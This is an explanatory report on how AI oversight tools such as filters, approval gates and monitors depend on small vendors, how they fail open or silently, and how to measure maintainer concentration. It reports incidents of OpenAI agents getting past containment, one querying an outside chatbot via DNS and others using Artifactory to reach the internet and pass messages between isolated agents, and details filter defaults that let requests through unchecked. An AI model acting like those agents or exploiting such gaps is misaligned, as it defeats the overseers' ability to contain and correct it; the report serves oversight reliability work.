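# How AI Oversight Depends on the Small Vendors and Maintainers Behind Its Tools

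## What AI oversight tools do and who maintains them

AI oversight tools are programs that people use to test, watch, record or restrict what an AI system does. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or running code. A company that deploys an agent usually needs several oversight tools. One scores the model on test questions before release. Others check the text going in and out, hold risky steps until someone approves them, keep a record, or raise an alert when the agent's behaviour looks wrong.

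Like any software, these tools stop working properly if no one maintains them. Model providers change the interfaces that other programs use to reach their models, attackers find security holes, and old filters miss new kinds of misuse. A program's maintainer is the person or organization that fixes, updates and releases it. An oversight tool's maintainer may be a division of Google, a government institute or a start-up with a handful of engineers. A small vendor is a company, non-profit or volunteer group whose work stops if it loses a few people or one contract.

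A dependency is any software or service that a program needs to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so an organisation can rely on a small vendor it has never heard of.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee of a travel company asks an AI agent to cancel a customer's booking and refund the money. One of the oversight tools has done its work before the employee makes the request, and the others act at different points between the request and the refund.

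That one is the evaluation tool, which runs tests on a model and scores the results. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, for example, a test combines a dataset of prompts and target answers, a "solver" that puts each prompt to the model, and a scorer that grades the output, sometimes using another model. For the travel agent, the dataset might hold several hundred invented refund requests, a few of them fraudulent. Somebody then decides whether the score is good enough for release. If nothing can be released without that decision, it works as a gate, a check that must approve a request, an action or a release before it goes ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. A model moves from research to staff use, and then to the public, only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards at each step, as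 the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The employee's request then goes through a gateway, a program that routes an organisation's calls to AI models. Langfuse, a company with a competing product, describes the start-up Helicone's gateway as a proxy between the customer's application and the model provider. That position makes a gateway a convenient place to attach filters and logging, but it also means that one fault there can affect every request.

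An input filter checks text before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply. Many filters are classifiers, models that turn a text into a score, which the organisation compares with a threshold. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, returns a number between 0 and 1 for how "toxic" a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that this number does not measure how severe or how common the abuse is. They also note that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. Other filters look for dangerous help. OpenAI runs classifiers against cyberattacks and bioweapons work on the models its own staff use, configured the same way as for the public.

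The model now proposes refunding £640 to the card on file. An approval gate holds the action until a person or a program approves it. The travel company might let refunds under £50 pass automatically and send the rest to a supervisor. OpenAI generally requires employees using Codex, its coding agent, to work with Auto-Review, which sends operations that look risky back to the user.

Once the supervisor approves the refund, the payment goes through, and a log store keeps the prompts, replies, actions and approvals. Langfuse's software collects these records asynchronously, so logging does not delay the refund.

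The last tool is the monitor, which examines a running AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises alerts. Monitors differ a lot in how soon they act. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviewed an agent's tool use and internal reasoning after each session ended, and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company had several layers of monitoring by October 2026. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical state. The layers above it are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and human responders. In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who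 may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

A monitor with a pause button can stop an agent, as a gate can, but only after the agent has acted. On 20 September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent working on a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. By OpenAI's account, its monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Most of the delay came from how people handled the alert.

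### How a tool loses its maintainer

Any of these tools can lose the people behind it, in one of five ways:

- The maintainer stops work on the tool and turns to something else.
- The owners sell the company or project, and the buyer decides whether outside customers may keep using the tool.
- The maintainer closes down, and whatever it ran on its own computers goes offline.
- A grant or contract ends, so the paid staff leave although the program is still there to download.
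- An attacker takes over the account from which the maintainer publishes releases and sends out malicious code as an ordinary update, as happened with the open-source gateway LiteLLM.

An oversight tool can stay in service after its vendor is sold. When the documentation company Mintlify bought Helicone in March 2026, *Helicone is joining Mintlify* (Gottdank, 2026) told customers that the service would stay live "for the foreseeable future" in maintenance mode, with security updates, bug fixes and support for new models. Langfuse, which isn't neutral because it wants their business, tells the same customers that Helicone is no longer actively developed and that they should export their data early. The two statements are compatible, since a product can receive repairs for years without anyone adapting it to new kinds of agent.

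A tool may also be shut down even if its owner is large. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API and rules out direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Google, which owns Jigsaw, could afford to run the service but no longer considered it important enough, a risk that even a careful check of the maintainer's finances would not have revealed.

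### Four ways to obtain a tool

How much damage the loss does depends on how the user got the tool. An organisation can build it in-house, take an open-source program that anyone may use and change, buy a commercial program and run it on its own computers, or subscribe to a hosted service. A hosted service runs on the vendor's computers, so customers lose it when the vendor switches it off.

| How the user got the tool | What the user still holds if the maintainer disappears | What the user has to find elsewhere |
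|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Code and data | Engineers who understand the code |
| Open source | Code, the right to change it, and data on the user's own computers | Fixes, releases and expertise |
| Self-hosted commercial | A working copy for as long as the licence allows, and the data; usually no source code | Fixes, and often a replacement |
| Hosted service | Whatever the user exported in time | The whole tool |

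When an organization maintains its own oversight tools, it can lose the people who maintain them if its engineers resign or move to another project. That can be as damaging as a vendor's closure, and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

A product can move between rows. The monitoring company WhyLabs released its platform as open source under the permissive Apache 2 licence on 23 January 2025, and kept the hosted version open to existing customers for another 45 days, until 9 March. Customers with spare engineers could download the code and run it themselves, but those that had paid for hosting because they lacked such engineers could do much less with the same legal rights. The open code also depended on Highcharts, a commercial charting library with its own licence terms, to draw the graphs in some dashboards.

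Perspective API shows that a hosted service can leave little behind when it shuts down. It began as a tool for moderating comment sections, but AI developers also adopted it. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on it, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to check their models' output for toxicity and to clean training data. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29.

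Those users had trouble well before the shutdown notice, because Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers or a public list of changes. In a 2023 experiment cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 models on a well-known toxicity benchmark also changed, although the models were the same. A developer that compared this year's model with last year's published score could have seen an improvement that came entirely from changes to the scoring service.

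Researchers can score old and new outputs together until 31 December, when the service ends. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that others can still study how the classifier behaved. However, those scores don't show how it would have scored the output of a model released in 2027.

### Who uses the tools

AI developers are the best placed to do without outside maintainers, and the largest build much of their own oversight. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitor that finds a problem sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model,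 the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that takes time to expire. The check works even if the researcher who wrote the job did not include a stop function, because it happens where the model runs.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, every request it covers is refused until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where a check lets actions through whenever it is unavailable. At OpenAI, it covers all research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to the rest. A vendor's sale or bankruptcy cannot directly switch off a system like this.

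Even so, OpenAI has also used outside software. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), it had used a training dashboard from Neptune, a Polish start-up, for more than a year when it agreed to buy the company in December 2025. The dashboard displays measurements from a training run so that researchers can follow and debug the run. That makes it an oversight tool in the broad sense, though its main purpose is to help people build better models.

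A second case, closer to containment, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞, they did it through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to bring software packages into its research systems. The models wrote files into Artifactory to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and they reached the internet through the same program. Artifactory is a commercial product of JFrog, a listed company rather than a small vendor, and JFrog was still maintaining it. The incident still shows that containment built in-house can depend on outside software, and that an attacker or a model may target that software.

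Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models they did not build. They need tools that work with many developers' models and give results other institutes can compare, which favours shared open-source software. A government body can also maintain a tool itself, as the UK institute does with Inspect, and the tool's future then depends on a public budget.

The organisations that deploy models, like the travel company, are the largest and most varied group. Few of them have the staff to build a gateway or a monitor, so start-ups now sell these tools to them. Gottdank recalls that when Helicone began, in early 2023, companies everywhere were building products on GPT models, and its founders saw a gap in the market for software to show those companies what the models were doing. Three years later the founders had sold the business. For a deployer, such a tool may be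 the only safeguard preventing an agent from misusing a customer's bank account, whereas OpenAI has several other layers of protection.

It is hard for outsiders to establish how many developers depend on small vendors, and for which tools, because no public inventory of the software behind developers' oversight tools appears to exist. The nearest thing is the AI bill of materials, which *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defines as a machine-readable list of the datasets, model versions, libraries, configurations and dependencies in an AI system. Such a list could include the libraries inside a monitor, but in practice the format serves people who want to reuse a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, focuses on what those users need to know, such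 as the training data, the licence and the base model. A complete bill of that kind could still leave out the gateway in front of the model and the company that maintains it. Neptune's role at OpenAI became clear to outsiders through an acquisition, and Artifactory's through a security breach. Dependencies that have not yet led to such an event are much harder to see.

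## What happens to an AI system when its monitor or gate fails

When an oversight tool stops working, the AI system it oversees often keeps running. A setting chosen beforehand determines what the system can do during the outage. Often this setting is a default that the tool's maintainer picked and the customer never changed.

Suppose the travel company's approval gate for larger refunds crashes on a Saturday morning. If it fails open, the agent pays every refund it proposes, including the fraudulent ones. If it fails closed, customers with large refunds wait until an engineer repairs it. A tool can also fail silently, which means it still runs but detects less. For instance, an update to the booking software might rename the field that holds the refund amount, so the gate reads every refund as £0 and approves it.

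Who is harmed depends on how the monitor or gate fails. Failing closed immediately hurts the company and its honest customers, whose complaints alert an engineer to the fault but also give managers a reason to switch the gate off. Failing open keeps the service running, but the unchecked actions may harm the company itself or, where the tool filters advice about self-harm, a user who had no idea the filter existed. Silent failure does similar harm, usually for longer, because nobody gets an error message. It also leaves a misleading log, so an auditor who reads it six months later will see that the gate approved each refund and may conclude that the gate was working.

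Only a tool that can stop the agent can fail closed. A monitor that only raises alerts fails open, because the agent never waits for it, unless the operator stops the agent when the monitor goes silent. Even OpenAI's Control Room, which fails closed, halts an individual job only after a monitor or a person has reported a problem. If the monitor stopped working, it would report nothing, and the job would keep running unless something else checked that the monitor was working.

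Blocking everything isn't always safe either. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that take instructions from a language model. The gate rejects ordinary actions whenever it cannot verify them, but a robot that is gripping someone's arm still needs to let go. The gate therefore allows a small set of actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking a person for help. The paper also warns that the robot's controller should never carry out the model's raw command just because the gate has crashed.

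### What filters do by default

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, has a content filter that fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without it. The customer's program receives the model's text and HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` part of the response. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, and those who don't will show their users unfiltered text without knowing it.

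The open-source gateway LiteLLM has the opposite default in its general interface for outside filters, which it calls guardrails. Under the default settings in LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway stops a request if it cannot reach the filter or if the filter returns any other error. Operators can reverse either setting. LiteLLM describes the broader override as "a complete bypass on failure" and logs every use of it at critical level so that operators can set an alarm on it.

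Individual filters in the same gateway have their own defaults for handling failures. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and PromptGuard integrations block requests by default when the filter is unreachable. Its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which uses a filter from the security company Gray Swan, instead lets requests proceed by default after an error, a reply without a usable score, or a timeout (30 seconds unless changed).

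A filter's default setting can also keep a gateway's fail-closed setting from working. Fiddler, an AI monitoring vendor, supplies a filter for the LiteLLM gateway that looks for passwords and personal data. If one of the filter's internal checks crashes or times out, Fiddler's server by default still sends LiteLLM a normal reply. LiteLLM registers no error, so its fail-closed setting doesn't take effect. A customer who wants to block unscanned requests has to set Fiddler's failure mode to closed as well. Fiddler recommends this for sensitive uses but keeps the open default for backward compatibility.

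| Filter | Default when the check cannot run | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Lets the request through | An error object inside a successful response |
| LiteLLM's general guardrail interface | Blocks the request | An error |
| Vigil Guard and PromptGuard, through LiteLLM | Block the request | An error |
| Gray Swan Cygnal, through LiteLLM | Lets the request through | A log entry |
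| Fiddler, when an internal check fails | Lets the request through | A normal reply |

Developers can run filters inside their own programs, without a gateway. Mend, a software security company, publishes a library of checks for this. By default, a request can continue when a check fails to run, and the developer's code has to inspect the results to detect the failure.

Programmers also write fail-open behaviour into agents themselves. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model, and worked out what each program ought to check. In 30 of the agents, they found a total of 146 gaps where the program responded to an invalid reply by using a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. Only some of these calls serve as safety checks, and the immediate danger was mostly small. The researchers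 judged 23 of the 146 gaps technically exploitable, and closing them would have narrowed one attack and stopped none outright. Fail-open behaviour is much more serious where the program treats the model's reply as approval for an action.

### Tools that run but detect less

Silent failures are hard to study because there is no outage to count. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) therefore starts from public repairs to open-source frameworks for AI applications. One repair was to NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Its pattern detector had found forbidden text, but the positive result was not connected to the decision to block, so the text went out anyway and a better detector would not have stopped it. Invariant, a policy checker, detected a forbidden action but discarded the finding because the label marking the action as pending was attached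 to a different object.

Liao ran the versions before and after each repair on the same harmless marker, or "canary", placed only where the repair made a difference. A case counted only if the older version missed the marker, or found it and did nothing, and the newer version handled it correctly. Eighteen cases from 11 groups of projects met these criteria, four of them from LiteLLM. In 14, the fault reached a point where the software should have blocked, changed or interrupted something. Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the cases, and ordinary functional tests passed in all five, which helps explain how such faults get into a release.

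We can't estimate how common the problem is from these 18 cases. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce, and a random batch of 55 merged code changes contained none. The method can also find only faults that someone has already repaired. When a project has lost its maintainer, nobody writes the repair, so the same fault would remain and never appear in a study like this one.

An out-of-date component can also weaken a filter that its own vendor maintains well. Fiddler can scan the files an agent reads only if the LiteLLM gateway extracts their text and passes it on, which LiteLLM has done since version 1.97.0. No Fiddler setting can make up for an older version. LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 also accept a setting to block requests on any filter error but ignore it without warning, so an operator who reads the configuration file could wrongly believe that the setting is in force.

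A filter may also work when a model is reached one way but not another. In December 2025 a customer reported that a custom Microsoft filter blocked text in the "Try it out" interface but not when an agent called the same model. Testing the filter only in that interface would have missed the failure. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the older agent workflow might not apply such filters consistently. This is a single support thread, so the fault may be isolated.

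Evaluation tools have a similar weakness, since an update to a library can change a model's score without producing an error. Operators can adapt Liao's canary to filters and gates by sending a known forbidden message along the route that real requests take, perhaps once an hour, and raising an alarm if it gets through. This takes few resources, but someone has to add a new canary whenever the software gains a new kind of input.

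### Days without a working check

A check usually needs several components. The travel company's filter might need the gateway, the filter program, the cloud service that runs it and a database of company rules. If the check needs all of them and they fail independently, the share of the time it works, A, is the product of the components' own shares:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

The inputs here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative, not measured. If a check depends on four components that each work 99.5% of the time, it works 0.995⁴, or 98.0%, of the time and is down for about 7.2 days a year. At a million requests a day, an average of about 19,900 a day would arrive while the check is down, and the system would either pass them unchecked or block them, depending on how it fails. These requests would come in bursts, with none for weeks and then several hundred thousand in an afternoon.

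This figure covers only temporary outages and leaves out the chance that a vendor disappears, for example by permanently shutting down a hosted service. The expected loss from a vendor disappearing is the yearly probability that it happens multiplied by the time needed to replace the vendor. With a 10% chance and 60 days, the expected loss from one vendor is 6 days a year, close to the figure for all the chain's ordinary outages. If each of the four components came from a different vendor with the same risk, the total would be about 24 days.

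An average of 6 days a year also obscures the length of the outage. The company has no check for 60 days in one year out of ten, and loses no days in the other nine. Many companies could keep an agent switched off for an afternoon while someone repairs a gate, but far fewer could do so for 60 days. Even if a system fails closed in a short outage, managers may well decide to run it unchecked in a long one.

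Advance notice reduces the loss. WhyLabs gave customers of its hosted service 45 days' notice. A customer who started work on the first day and needed 60 days to switch would be without the tool for 15 days, which cuts the expected loss from 6 days a year to 1.5. A customer who could switch within 45 days would have no gap.

The same multiplication works for silent failure, using the time until somebody notices instead of the time needed to find a new vendor. A 10% yearly chance of a fault that goes unnoticed for 90 days adds 9 expected days of silent failure a year. The vendor's uptime statistics would not show these days as failures, because the tool was running throughout.

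### Why a second monitor helps less than it seems

An operator can run two monitors so that one still works when the other fails. If each is down for a fraction q of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together for q² of the time. With q at 0.02, that is 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year.

Two monitors that share a dependency will do worse than this. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a number called β, the share of a component's failures that also take out its partner. The shared causes put both monitors out of action for βq of the time. Each one also fails separately for (1 − β)q of the time, and those separate failures coincide for the square of that amount. The fraction of time with no monitor at all is therefore about

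βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.02 and β at 0.2, this gives 0.43%, or about 37 hours a year with no monitor working. A single monitor would be down for more than seven days a year, so the second is worth having, but 37 hours is over ten times the result of the calculation for unrelated failures. Shared causes account for nearly all of that time. Adding a third monitor with the same shared dependency would lower the figure only to 0.40%, whereas keeping two monitors and reducing β to 0.05 would lower it to 0.14%.

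Nobody appears to have published a measured β for AI oversight tools. Monitors from different vendors may share a gateway, a cloud, or an underlying model, which suggests that β is not close to zero. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, and two monitors in one cloud would probably share infrastructure.

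Using two model providers may not be enough either. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, disrupted services at both OpenAI and Anthropic (ThousandEyes, 2025). A company running one monitor on each provider's model could have lost both monitors at once.

A second filter can also be placed where it can't make up for the first one's failure. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* gives an example with a fast filter followed by a strict one. The gateway allows any request that passes the fast filter and sends only the rest to the strict one. This avoids running two checks on ordinary traffic. But if the fast filter silently stops detecting anything, every request passes it and the strict filter never runs.

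### Whether a large vendor is safer

Two well-documented outages suggest that buying from large vendors instead of small ones protects a customer from breakdowns less than one might expect. Both involved ordinary security software, which inspected activity and blocked some of it, much as AI oversight tools do.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from inside the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a routine update with new detection rules for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting Windows crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input fields in rules of this type and the 20 values that Falcon supplied. Earlier rules, and the rules that CrowdStrike used in testing, accepted anything in the last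 field, so Falcon had never needed the missing value. When one of the new rules required it, Falcon tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the rules in stages, which could have exposed the fault on a small group of machines. By 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

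The crashes were a crude form of failing closed, because the affected computers stopped running altogether instead of running unprotected. Computers that had not crashed kept their protection, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, and those running Linux or macOS never used the faulty file.

The Cloudflare outage began in a tool that scores web requests by how likely they are to come from bots. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the scoring model reads. The file normally listed about 60 features of a request. The software had a limit of 200 and crashed when the new file exceeded it. Cloudflare refreshed the file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network, so the fault spread quickly. At first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering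 and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare's system failed in different ways depending on which product and version a customer used. Its newer proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, failed closed and returned error pages. The older proxy showed no errors but gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers' rules would have treated that score as the mark of a bot and turned away real visitors, so a silent failure can block legitimate traffic as well as let unwanted traffic through. The company's login service failed closed, and most people who tried to sign in could not. Its email security product kept delivering mail but became worse at detecting spam because it lost a source of reputation data.

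The companies' size did not prevent either outage, and it made both much wider because each company sent one faulty file to a very large number of machines. Both files were part of normal maintenance. Security vendors need to send out new detection rules quickly because attackers change their methods, and oversight tools also need quick updates for this reason. An abandoned tool would have avoided this kind of accident, but it would also have missed every attack that its last update did not cover.

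Size did help with the repair. Cloudflare had engineers working on the problem within minutes and restored most traffic in about three hours. CrowdStrike wrote one of its fixes on the day of the crash. A vendor with four engineers might have responded as quickly, or might have had nobody available who knew the code. For a customer, a large vendor may be no less likely to have an outage, and it may raise β because so many other services depend on it. Its main advantage is that it is less likely to go out of business, but it can still shut down the tool, as users of Google's Perspective API have found.

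## How to measure how few people a tool depends on

Even at a large vendor, very few people may understand a tool well enough to repair it, so customers can't infer that number from the vendor's size. Software engineers estimate it with the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble.

The worry about a tool depending on too few people goes back at least to 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fictitious death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, on Python's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Python no longer has this problem because it has since gained a large community of developers, but a filter that a start-up released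 last year might well have it.

In a team of five, everybody knows who the indispensable people are. In a large project, though, there may be nobody with a complete view of it, as Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bus Factor In Practice*. Most methods therefore use the version history, which records every change to the code (called a commit) and who made it. Anyone can download the history of an open-source project, so an outsider can estimate its truck factor without asking the maintainer.

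### From commits to a truck factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, set out a method that later studies have used as a standard of comparison. It has five steps, and a program can carry out all of them:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, images, examples and code copied from other projects.
2. Merge duplicate identities, since one person may commit under several names or email addresses. The program merges accounts that share an email address or whose names differ by at most one character.
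3. Trace each file's history, including any renaming, and record who created the file and who changed it.
4. Decide who counts as an author of each file.
5. Remove the authors one at a time, starting with whoever has the most files, until the remaining authors cover fewer than half of the files. The number removed is the truck factor.

An "author" here means someone who could maintain the file from now on, which may include people who joined long after its creation. To find them, the method gives each developer a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

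DOA = 3.293 + 1.098·FA + 0.164·DL − 0.321·ln(1 + AC)

FA, for first authorship, is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL, for deliveries, is the number of changes the developer has made to the file. AC, for acceptances, is the number of changes everyone else has made to it. Each further change by other people lowers the score by less than the one before, because of the natural logarithm, ln. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

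A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293, the constant in the formula, and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six projects. They compared the resulting authors with a ranking of developers by the number of lines they were the last to modify, and 91% of the authors were among the top three.

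Suppose one developer created a file and made 20 changes to it, and a colleague made 30. The creator scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 20 − 0.321 × ln 31, or 6.57. The colleague doesn't get the 1.098 points for creating the file but gets more for changes, and scores 3.293 + 0.164 × 30 − 0.321 × ln 21, or 7.24. Both scores are above 3.293, and the creator's is 91% of the colleague's, so both count as authors. A third person who had made five changes would score 2.85 and would not count.

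The formula contains no dates, so the creator in this example could have left the project years ago and would still count as an author until the colleague made a 39th change.

Suppose a project has ten files. Ana alone wrote five, Ana and Ben wrote one together, Ben alone wrote two, and Chloe wrote the last two. The program removes Ana first because she has the most files. Five files still have an author, and the program continues because that is half of the total. It removes Ben next, which leaves only Chloe's two files covered, so it stops with a truck factor of 2. If Ana alone had written the shared file, removing her would leave only four files covered, and the truck factor would be 1. The authorship of a single file can therefore change whether a small project appears to depend on one person or two.

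The program removes the biggest author first because checking every possible combination of departures would take far too long in a project with hundreds of developers. This shortcut may occasionally miss a smaller group whose loss would do the same damage.

### Results from 133 popular projects

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. All were ordinary software, such as web frameworks and databases. The researchers started with the 100 most popular projects in each of six groups of programming languages, then dropped those in the bottom quarter for number of developers, commits or files. The sample therefore isn't made up of abandoned hobby projects.

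Of the 133 projects, 45 had a truck factor of 1 and 42 had a truck factor of 2, which together make up 65% of the sample. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. Backbone, a popular library for building web applications, had 248 developers but only six authors, and a truck factor of 2. The number of contributors on a project's front page is therefore a poor guide to how many people could keep it going.

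To check these figures, the researchers posted questions to developers publicly in the 114 projects that allowed it and got usable answers from 62. Among the clear replies, developers in 49 of 58 projects (84%) agreed at least partly that the people the method had identified were the main developers, but only 30 of 57 (53%) agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble.

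The method thus seems fairly good at finding the main developers but much less reliable at predicting what happens without them. In 21 of the 27 projects whose developers rejected the truck factor, they said somebody else could take over. Some had evidence. Homebrew-cask, which installs Mac applications, had already lost its one key author and was doing fine, partly because it had thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. But developers who are asked in public whether their project would survive without a colleague have an obvious reason to be optimistic. A GitHub employee had written 78% of the files in PocketHub, an Android app for using GitHub, and the project was almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it.

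The time it takes to find a new maintainer also matters. When the main author of Metrics, a library for measuring how programs perform, left the project, some problems went unresolved for a long time before another developer offered to maintain it. Many users of a measurement library can tolerate that delay. A company that relies on a filter to catch new kinds of attack would be exposed to them until someone took over, even if the project later recovered completely. Such departures are not rare. In a later study cited by Jabrayilzade and colleagues, 16% of 1,932 open-source projects had lost all their key developers.

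### Why two truck factors may not be comparable

A tool's truck factor can change greatly depending on which files one counts. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, uses thousands of short recipes written by outside contributors, each of which tells it how to install one program. Avelino and colleagues found that Homebrew's truck factor was 250 with the recipes included and 2 without them, because hundreds of people could update a recipe but very few could repair the program that runs it.

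Oversight tools often consist of a core and many separate parts. A gateway such as LiteLLM has separate integrations for many filters, and an evaluation tool may include a large collection of tests. If outsiders write most of these parts, the truck factor for the whole project could be reassuringly high even though only one or two people maintain the core.

The scoring formula also makes a big difference. Avelino and colleagues gave the web framework Rails a truck factor of 9. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, got 455 using the same removal rule with a newer formula, which accounts for lines added, file size and the time since a developer's last commit. Rails changed in the decade between the studies, but it is very unlikely to have become fifty times more resilient.

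There is also no agreement on how much abandoned code a project can tolerate, and the 50% limit is an assumption. When Jabrayilzade and colleagues surveyed 269 engineers, most thought a project would be in trouble before even 20% of its files had lost their authors. With a 20% limit, the ten-file project above would have a truck factor of 1, because Ana's departure would leave five files without an author.

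Other studies count commits and ignore who wrote which file. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) assigns a bus factor of 1 if a single author made 80% of all commits. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) instead counts the developers needed to reach 50% of commits in each of 189.9 million projects. It found that merging duplicate identities raised the share of projects that rest on a single developer from 90.15% to 96.48%. Most of these are one-person projects that few others use, so the percentages are weak evidence about widely used software. The increase still shows that counting one person as two makes a project look safer than it is.

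Add-ons, undetected duplicates and a generous limit all raise the truck factor. A customer should therefore treat a low figure as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't be reassured by a high one until they know how it was calculated. Comparing two tools makes sense only if the same program calculated both figures with the same settings.

### The packages that most companies use

An oversight tool also depends on the people who maintain the software packages it uses. Public download counts are a weak guide to which open-source packages matter most, because automated systems may download the same package thousands of times a day. Companies also rarely publish what software they run. *Census II* (2022) and *Census III* (2024), two studies by Frank Nagle and colleagues for the Linux Foundation and Harvard University, instead used private data from several firms that scan their customers' software,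 usually to find security holes or licence problems. These scans list the open-source packages in the software. The researchers pooled the lists and ranked the packages by how often they appeared.

*Census II* drew on more than half a million observations from thousands of companies, and *Census III* on more than 12 million from over 10,000 companies. Both count the dependencies of dependencies. They rank packages separately if they come from npm, the main JavaScript collection, because JavaScript developers tend to split their code into many tiny packages, which would otherwise crowd out everything else.

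*Census III* found that one developer had made more than 80% of the commits in 17% of the top 50 projects outside npm, and that one or two developers had in 40%. These are among the most widely used packages in commercial software, so heavy use evidently doesn't guarantee a large team. The figures are not truck factors as Avelino and colleagues define them, so the 17% doesn't mean that concentration has halved since they found a truck factor of 1 in 34% of their projects.

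The censuses can also miss widely used oversight tools, because their scans only find packages inside the applications that companies build. A monitor that runs on a vendor's computers would not appear, however many companies relied on it. The censuses are therefore better at identifying the ordinary packages used to build oversight tools than at ranking the tools themselves.

### What commits leave out

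People can understand a project well without writing much of its code. A senior engineer may review everyone else's changes and make the main design decisions in meetings, yet hardly appear in the version history. Engineers surveyed for *Bus Factor In Practice* ranked commits as the most important way of creating and sharing knowledge, followed by code reviews and then discussions of reported problems. The study also cites Ferreira and colleagues, who found that in a third of the projects they examined, some key engineers contributed mainly through work the code repository did not record.

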